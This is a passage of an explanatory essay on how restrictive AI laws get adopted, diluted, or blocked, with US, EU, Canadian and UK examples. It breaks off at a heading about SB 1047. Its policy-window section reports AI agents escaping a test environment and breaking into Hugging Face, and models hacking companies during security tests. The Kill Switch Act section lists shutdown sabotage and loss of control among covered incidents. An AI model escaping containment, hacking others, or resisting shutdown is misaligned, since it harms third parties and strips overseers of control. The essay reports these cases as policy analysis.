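# How the political feasibility of restrictive AI rules changes over time

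## Restrictive AI rules and the ways they are weakened

A restrictive AI rule is a law, regulation, order or formal commitment that forbids, limits or sets conditions on developing, selling or using artificial intelligence. The European Union has a broad one, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since (Cooley law firm briefing, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in December 2026, while states continued to legislate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

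Many restrictive AI rules change before they become binding or soon after. Political feasibility is the chance that a rule is adopted and is still binding at a given later date. The definition includes both because passing a rule and keeping it are separate contests, often with different participants.

### From disclosure to prohibition

The lightest rules require disclosure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the state's 2026 law on software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or loans. Businesses that use such software must notify the people affected, and must explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision. Other disclosure rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have required those with more than $500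 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

An audit requirement goes further because an outsider checks the company's claims. The same draft would have required licensed independent auditors to inspect each large developer every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

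Licensing forbids an activity until a government permits it. The United States already does this with advanced AI chips, and the Commerce Department approves individual Chinese companies as buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bans and pauses are the most restrictive rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the AI Act has banned social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and most emotion recognition at work since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A pause stops training or release for a limited time. Lau and colleagues mention a related proposal from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, to give government authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

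Milder rules can be weakened while harsher ones survive. European legislators postponed the AI Act's conditions on "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, but kept its bans and even added to them.

### Four legal forms, and who can undo each

The legal form of a rule determines whose agreement its opponents need to change it. A US federal statute can be amended or repealed only by a later statute, which needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Courts can also suspend or strike down a statute. An EU "regulation" such as the AI Act is a statute in this sense, despite its name, and amending it requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The most recent amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took a little over eight months, from the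 Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to entry into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

An agency regulation is a rule with the force of law that a government agency writes under powers from the legislature. In the United States, an agency generally has to repeal a regulation by the same process it used to make it. According to Bowers and Sheffner's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (2021), the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration* estimates that this process usually takes around a year. Even suspending a published regulation generally requires the same steps. The agency must also give a court good reasons for the change and address earlier factual findings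 that weigh against it. Congress can also overturn a regulation, through ordinary legislation or a fast-track procedure, or deny the money to carry it out.

Agency guidance, which explains how an agency interprets the law, has much less protection. A new administration can usually withdraw it without asking for public comment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*.

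Executive orders are even easier to remove. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021) explains that an order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but that any later president can revoke it immediately with a new order, without consulting Congress. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order on notices about union membership, which Clinton revoked in 1993. George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Congress can nullify an order that rests on powers it delegated, but a president who supports the order can veto the attempt. One study Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. Congress can also write an order's terms into statute, so that a president can no longer revoke them alone.

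A company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it chooses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office. The June 2026 draft would have given the office itself a statutory basis.

### How a rule weakens

A rule can lose force at seven points, listed here in the order in which they can first occur.

1. Legislators cut a bill while they draft it, by dropping a duty or raising a threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. A change to that one number could free a company from the whole bill.
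2. A president or governor vetoes the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026; he signed it.
3. Lawmakers postpone the date on which duties begin. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was due to start on 1 February 2026 until the state moved the date to June, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI* Act.
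4. An amendment narrows the rule. The EU's Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach and left the Commission to add AI requirements under separate machinery law, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.
5. A higher level of government overrides the rule. Where federal law displaces state law, the term is preemption. Floor preemption displaces only state laws weaker than the federal rule and leaves stricter ones standing.
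6. The authority in charge does not enforce the rule, because it lacks either the staff or the will.
7. The legislature repeals it.

Courts can interrupt this sequence at any time after enactment. A federal court temporarily barred enforcement of Colorado's 2024 act two months before it was due to take effect (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

Non-enforcement is the hardest of the seven to observe, since the text of the rule stays the same. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before those powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That number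 is a reason to doubt enforcement, but it isn't evidence of neglect, since by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Dilution leaves a rule in place but reduces what it requires, whom it covers or how it is enforced. It can be hard to distinguish from repeal. Colorado's legislature formally repealed its 2024 AI act and re-enacted it in new terms. National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) reports that the new version dropped the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments. Notice duties and some consumer rights replaced them. Whether Colorado's rule survived may depend on whether one cares more about notice or testing.

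A single amendment can also loosen some restrictions and add others. The Omnibus delayed duties, eased requirements for some businesses and added prohibited practices, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing from the law firm White & Case.

### Feasibility as a product

The two parts of the definition combine by multiplication. Let A be the chance of adoption, and let h₁, h₂ and so on be the chance that the rule is gutted in each year after adoption, given that it has lasted until then. The chance that it exists and still binds after T years is

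F(T) = A × (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

Suppose a hypothetical rule has a 40% chance of being adopted and, if adopted, a 25% chance of being gutted in each following year. The chance that it is adopted and not gutted after one year is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%. That chance falls to 22.5% after two years and to 0.40 × 0.75³, or about 17%, after three.

If supporters raise the chance of adoption from 40% to 60% and the yearly risk of weakening stays at 25%, the chance that the rule is adopted and still intact three years later rises to about 25%. If they leave the chance of adoption at 40% but cut the yearly risk to 10%, it rises to about 29%. A drafting concession that loses some votes but makes the rule harder to attack later can therefore be worth making, at least for supporters who care more about having the rule intact in the third year than about getting it adopted.

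The constant 25% risk is a simplification. The real risk is probably higher around known dates, such as the months before duties begin or the arrival of a new president. The result also depends on what counts as gutting a rule, as Colorado's case shows, so any estimate should specify which duty's survival it measures.

### Who pays and who benefits

The economist Mancur Olson gave a general reason why yearly risk might be high. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) he argued that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little to gain. A member of the large group gets the benefit whether or not she helps win it, so she has little reason to help.

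Suppose, for illustration, that an AI safety rule costs five companies $200 million a year each and is worth $5 a year to each of 300 million people. The public's total gain of $1.5 billion a year exceeds the companies' total loss of $1 billion. Yet each company has good reason to pay for lobbyists, while hardly anyone else has enough at stake to read the bill.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned this imbalance into a fourfold scheme, which the teaching handout *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* sets out:

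| | Concentrated benefits | Dispersed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| Dispersed costs | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Most safety rules for frontier developers belong in the top right cell. It is called "entrepreneurial" because such a rule needs a legislator or campaigner to take up the cause of people too scattered to press it themselves. Wilson did not think that industry always wins. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on *The Politics of Regulation*, the 1980 volume he edited, he sent students into government agencies to test "capture" theory because he believed it was misguided. The theory holds that regulators end up serving the industries they regulate.

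Not every AI rule fits that cell. In copyright disputes, authors, artists and record labels oppose AI developers, and both sides are organised and have a great deal at stake. Scattered interests can also gain organised defenders. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to federal pressure on state AI laws, as did the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Olson's argument is better read as an account of who has to work harder, and for how long. Compliance costs recur every year, so companies still have a reason to lobby after the public has moved on.

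### Veto points

A veto point is a stage at which one actor can stop a change, such as a committee, a chamber's vote or an executive's signature. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory on the actors at these stages, whom he called "veto players". His 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems* defined them as those whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. His later book, *Veto Players*, argues that policy becomes more stable as their number grows or their views diverge.

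In this theory, the status quo has the advantage, whether that is a rule or the absence of one. If a bill must clear five stages and has an 80% chance at each, it becomes law about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and its opponents need to win only once. After enactment, a repeal bill has to clear the same stages, and the rule's defenders need to win only once. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the standard expectation that, as a result, countries with more veto players can commit to a policy more credibly but adapt it less easily. The difficulty of adapting is a problem when the technology moves fast, because an outdated rule is as hard to change as a good one.

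Veto points protect a rule only if someone at them objects, and few legislators objected to Colorado's replacement bill, which passed the state Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Opponents can also bypass veto points, since a president can revoke an order, and an agency can leave a statute unenforced, without a vote in the legislature. The campaign against state AI laws shows the appeal of these routes. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. In the year after December 2025, the main attempts to override the laws came from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC disputes that a president or an agency has the power to override state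 laws.

Two drafting devices also change the odds. A must-pass bill is legislation that Congress has to enact, such as the annual defence bill, so a measure attached to it is hard to block. In late 2026 members of both parties wanted to tighten chip controls this way. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. As that date nears, the veto points work against the rule, because renewing it requires agreement at every one of them. The June 2026 draft had a sunset clause under which its audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years, along with its freeze on state laws.

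### Timeline of main episodes, 2024 to 2026

The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026) covers the White House framework, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) covers the replacement of Colorado's law.

| Date | Episode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Colorado enacts its AI Act | Mondaq |
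| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Cooley |
| 2 February 2025 | First EU bans start to apply | Legal 500 |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate strips a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | Broadband Breakfast |
| 19 November 2025 | European Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | Digital Policy Alert |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Order 14365 against state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
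| December 2025 | US agrees to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers | Lau and colleagues |
| 20 March 2026 | White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws | Los Angeles Times |
| 27 April 2026 | Federal court blocks enforcement of Colorado's 2024 act | Scace |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado's governor signs the replacement law | CBS News |
| 4 June 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan release a draft federal AI bill | Broadband Breakfast |
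| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a preemption statement | Broadband Breakfast |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
| 27 July 2026 | EU Digital Omnibus enters into force | White & Case |
| 2 August 2026 | European Commission gains power to fine AI model providers | Stan |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
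| 16 November 2026 | US Commerce Department restricts Chinese rental of advanced chips abroad | Lau and colleagues |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes floor preemption | Broadband Breakfast |

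## When legislatures act: shocks, attention and the calendar

A proposal for a restrictive AI rule can receive no action for years and then pass in two weeks. A widely supported bill can also lapse because the legislative session ends. Three older theories, none developed with AI in mind, offer possible explanations for this timing.

### Windows, attention and focusing events

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently of one another. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a crisis or a change in a statistic. Specialists write and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. Politics shifts with elections, public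 mood and pressure from organised groups.

A policy window is a limited period when a rule can pass because attention, an available proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon called people who prepare for such periods "policy entrepreneurs". They keep a proposal ready and present it as the answer to whatever is worrying officials at the time. If Kingdon was right, an AI accident will lead to a law mainly where somebody had already drafted one, and that law may not closely address what went wrong in the accident.

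The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in how attention ends. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes a cycle of five stages. Experts know about a problem before the public does. An event then alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually realise what the solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines, and the issue finally settles into a long period of lower attention with occasional revivals. Downs expected this cycle when most people do not suffer from the problem themselves and its causes also benefit many people or a powerful few. Both conditions roughly held for AI safety in 2023. On his account, supporters of a rule need to win before legislators start counting the costs, and almost any delay helps opponents. But he also thought that agencies and programmes created at the peak of attention usually outlast it, which gives supporters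 a reason to want even a modest statute early.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at practically the same time. He compared several kinds of disaster and found that their effects on Congress depended on who was ready to use them. After each earthquake, an established community of seismologists and engineers pressed for better preparation. There was no equivalent community for hurricanes, so the debate after them focused on relief. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 led to the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, in August 1990. Congress had been arguing about the subject since the 1970s.

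AI incidents fit Birkland's definition imperfectly. A company often learns of an incident before anyone else and has some choice about when to disclose it. The victim may be another company, with no damage to photograph and no constituents for legislators to visit. But AI safety has organised advocates, so on Birkland's account we would expect proposals soon after an incident, though not necessarily laws.

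### The window of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory stopped and no government imposed a moratorium, but the letter helped make AI risk a subject for legislators.

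On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. In September two of the subcommittee's members, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework with a licensing regime, an independent oversight body and legal liability for harms. Senators were paying attention to the problem, and the proposal had support from both parties and some from industry.

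The framework was an outline, however, and the Senate's leaders had chosen to educate members first. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December. At the first, he asked attendees including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg whether government should have a role in regulating AI. By his account everyone raised a hand, but the question was too general for a yes to commit anyone to specific legislative text.

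The White House and other governments moved faster, using measures that did not need a legislature's approval. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, which did not bind them to legislate. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published the results of the forums as a "roadmap" that left the writing of bills to committees. Its most definite recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence.

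Congress passed no general AI statute in this period, probably mainly because members had not agreed on a text. Proposals for licensing competed with proposals for liability, labelling, transparency and a commission. Political conditions were also unfavourable. Different parties controlled the two chambers, and the House had no elected speaker from 3 to 25 October 2023, when it could do almost no legislative work. The executive order may also have relieved some of the pressure to legislate, though that is hard to show.

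The EU experienced the same shock as the US, but its legislators needed only to amend an existing bill, while American legislators would have had to write one and find a majority for it. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament was still preparing its position when ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 Parliament added duties for the general-purpose models behind such products. Negotiators reached a deal that December, with the European elections of June 2024 as an effective deadline.

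### Two bills that ran out of time

A bill that is already before the legislature when a shock arrives may still not pass. Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, as part of a larger privacy bill called C-27. The House of Commons sent C-27 to committee in April 2023. That November the responsible minister proposed extensive amendments, partly to cover general-purpose systems, so ChatGPT's release gave the committee more to debate. The government had no majority, and from the autumn of 2024 a dispute over the release of documents blocked most business in the House.

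On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and at his request the Governor General prorogued Parliament. Prorogation ends a session, and unfinished government bills lapse unless the next session revives them. Canada's AI bill lapsed this way without ever being voted down, but it was already in trouble because it had not left committee after two and a half years. An election followed in April, and in June the new minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation.

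In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the July 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Once in government, it repeated the intention in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme for the parliamentary session, but listed no AI bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and in June that they had postponed it by at least another year in favour of a wider bill that would also cover copyright. They had still not published a bill by the end of 2025.

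The calendar explains less here, since Labour had a large majority and could have introduced a short bill at almost any time. It still mattered because each decision to wait meant missing a session's programme, and the next one might be a year or more away.

### What the shocks of 2026 met in the states

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By early August, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during security tests, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

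Illinois acted quickly after the Mythos announcement. Its Senate Bill 315 began in January 2025 as a placeholder titled "Business-Tech" and then stalled, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Senators revived it on 7 May 2026, and four days later Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that turned it into an AI safety bill. The placeholder had already completed its early readings, which saved time as the deadline for Senate passage approached. The Senate extended that deadline by a week and passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May. The House, facing its own deadline of 31 May, suspended one of its rules to speed up the committee stage and passed the bill by 110 to 0 on 27 May, 16 days after Edly-Allen filed the AI text.

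Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents within 72 hours and pay for an independent audit every year. No other state required annual audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

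Mythos may have helped with the speed and margin of the bill's passage, but it can't account for most of the content. Legislators had modelled the text on laws that California and New York enacted in late 2025, before Mythos. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Mythos, but he also cited a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and an attack on a water utility, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected to the audits, but sponsors kept them while making other concessions. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that amendments protected proprietary information, ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The July incident could not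 have played any part, since OpenAI disclosed its role two weeks after the governor signed.

A similar bill had failed in Utah a few months earlier. It used the same revenue threshold and cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after a White House letter of 12 February called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Comparing the two states can't show whether the Mythos shock or party politics explains the different outcomes, because Utah's legislature is Republican, like the administration that wrote the letter, and Illinois's is Democratic.

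Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, a broad AI law, owed even less to a single event. Senator James Maroney got earlier versions through the state Senate in 2024 and 2025, but they stalled in the House while Governor Ned Lamont opposed them. The 2026 bill had its committee hearing on 4 March, before the Mythos announcement. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill there, and Lamont signed it despite the group's request for a veto. Maroney's persistence and Lamont's willingness to accept the third version explain this law better than alarm does. Connecticut's regular session ended on 6 May, so when three leading Democrats in the state Senate called in July for stricter safety duties on AI developers, they asked the 2027 legislature to act (Looney, Duff and Maroney, 2026).

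California's session runs later, so its legislators were still at work when the summer's incidents became public. The session ended on 31 August, and the governor had until 30 September to sign or veto the bills they had passed, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) reports that 25 major bills on AI or privacy reached Governor Gavin Newsom, and that he signed 22.

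Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to check AI systems against state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Newsom signed both on 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said the public had learned that week of real threats to humanity from the most powerful systems, as La Nación's *California cambia las reglas para auditar la inteligencia artificial* reports. But both bills dated from early 2025, before the disclosure.

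Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and the ban on unregistered auditors was not due to start until 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of independent verifiers inside frontier companies and a government-verified "kill switch". The response to the summer's events is clearer in that order than in the two statutes.

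### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down entirely. The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop.

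If the department found a "covered incident", it could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and refusing could cost it $20 million a day. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage.

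Critics called the bill a knee-jerk reaction to one incident, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). But the draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident. Lieu seems to have had a proposal ready when a suitable problem arose, much as Kingdon would expect.

The early drafting may also explain why it is doubtful that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach, the event that made it famous. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures, and during other structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming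 as taking place in a controlled environment.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a different objection in *Reason*. He thought it very unlikely that officials could use such a power fast enough to stop an intrusion, and he worried that companies would do no more than the federal minimum. In an opinion article, Lieu used an episode from June to argue against the claim that government already has adequate tools. The Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models whose safeguards it considered inadequate. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and suspended access for everyone until the department lifted them later that month. Lieu argued that the government had no option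 between doing nothing and causing a worldwide shutdown. The episode is decent evidence for graduated powers, but it does not answer Thierer's objection about speed.

### Why a federal bill is harder to pass

In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Lieu will be better placed to do that because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November.

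The Senate is the larger obstacle. Opponents can prolong debate on most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues, so they will need four Republicans to reach 60 and eleven to override a presidential veto. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but it cannot include provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which rules out most safety regulation.

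The Senate can advance a bill without debate if no senator objects. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance a separate kill-switch bill, which would have let companies decide whether to use the switch. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it by objecting (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, and he offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would mean more delay, and the forums of 2023 gave him some reason to think so.

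AI bills that the Senate passes by unanimous consent sometimes become law. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House did not act before the Congress ended. Sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, the Senate passed it again by unanimous consent, the House approved it by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it that May. Having to start again delayed the bill by five months. It had a narrow target, the harm had identifiable victims, and there was hardly any organised opposition in Congress, so nobody used the delay to kill it.

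Members can get around these obstacles by attaching provisions to the annual defence bill, but its managers accept only some of them. The AI provisions that Lau and colleagues describe as candidates for the 2026 bill concern chip exports rather than model safety.

Competition among proposals has also returned. Besides the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a ban on superintelligence, two bills on liability for hacking by AI agents and several frameworks without bill text. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced another bill, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by 30, to review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts these mandatory reviews with the voluntary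 ones in the president's June order. Several of these proposals are complete bills, unlike the outlines of 2023, but their supporters have yet to choose among them.

### Which shocks produced law

| Shock | Legislature | Result | Time from shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU | New duties in the AI Act, a pending bill | 12 months to political deal, 20 to entry into force |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Canada | Pending bill lapsed | Lapsed after 25 months |
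| ChatGPT, November 2022 | US Congress | No general AI statute | None after four years |
| Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | US Congress | Take It Down Act | 16 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Illinois | SB 315 | 3 months to signature |
| Agent incidents, July 2026 | California | SB 813 and AB 1405, pending bills | 7 weeks to signature |
| Agent incidents, July 2026 | US Congress | Kill Switch Act in committee | None after four months |

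Where legislatures acted quickly, a draft law or a close model for one existed before the shock. This supports Kingdon, but Canada's government also had a draft and lacked the votes and parliamentary time to pass it. A draft seems almost necessary for acting quickly, but far from enough.

The table probably makes shocks look more powerful than they are, because a law that follows an event need not result from it. States often pass AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or roughly one in nine, according to Broadband Breakfast. California and New York adopted their frontier safety laws that year without anything comparable to the incidents of July 2026. Those laws may have influenced Illinois more than Mythos did.

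Congress had only four months after the July incidents, so its failure to act by November is weak evidence against any of the theories. Even after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress took 17 months to pass a statute. State calendars can also cause long delays. Texas, for example, holds a regular session only in odd-numbered years, from January to the end of May, so its legislators could not ordinarily respond to a shock in July 2026 until 2027.

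Downs's cycle suggests that bills usually fail during such waits. Attention to AI faded after 2023 much as he described, but it then returned, and in 2026 new incidents kept renewing it before it could fade again. AI was also a major issue in the November midterms, partly because of data centres, whose effects on electricity and land many voters experience directly. Downs expected attention to collapse when most people do not suffer from a problem, and that may be becoming less true of AI. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it intends to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. This might shorten the time between the next shock and an agreed bill.

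## Lobbying while a bill is being written

Illinois legislators considered an AI safety text for only 16 days. Most bills take longer, and companies use the time to ask for changes. California, New York and the EU all enacted laws on frontier models, but each law left out duties from an earlier draft. Whether one person could veto the whole bill seems to have strongly affected how much was cut.

### What lobbyists offer and threaten

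*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, wording and labour that a small staff can't produce. AI companies have a further advantage because they hold much of the relevant information, such as what a safety test costs and what it can detect. Legislators also copy wording from earlier laws. New York's law opens with findings that praise AI's contribution to wildfire forecasting, in a passage taken almost word for word from California's.

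Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. This weakens the threat, but a governor may still worry about losing jobs.

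Start-ups and universities make useful allies because legislators find it easier to refuse Google than a founder or professor from their district. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, organised a letter from founders against SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would harm academic research and open-source AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in Li's company, though academics without such ties raised similar objections. The final bill's $100 million cost threshold exempted nearly all start-ups and universities from direct duties, but many of them built on models that Meta gave away, and they feared that Meta would stop releasing them.

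The last method is to appeal to whoever can veto the bill. The California Senate had approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), so opponents had little reason to expect the legislature to stop it. In mid-August, before the Assembly voted, eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds majority in both chambers, but it has not done so for more than four decades.

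### SB 1047 from April to August 2024

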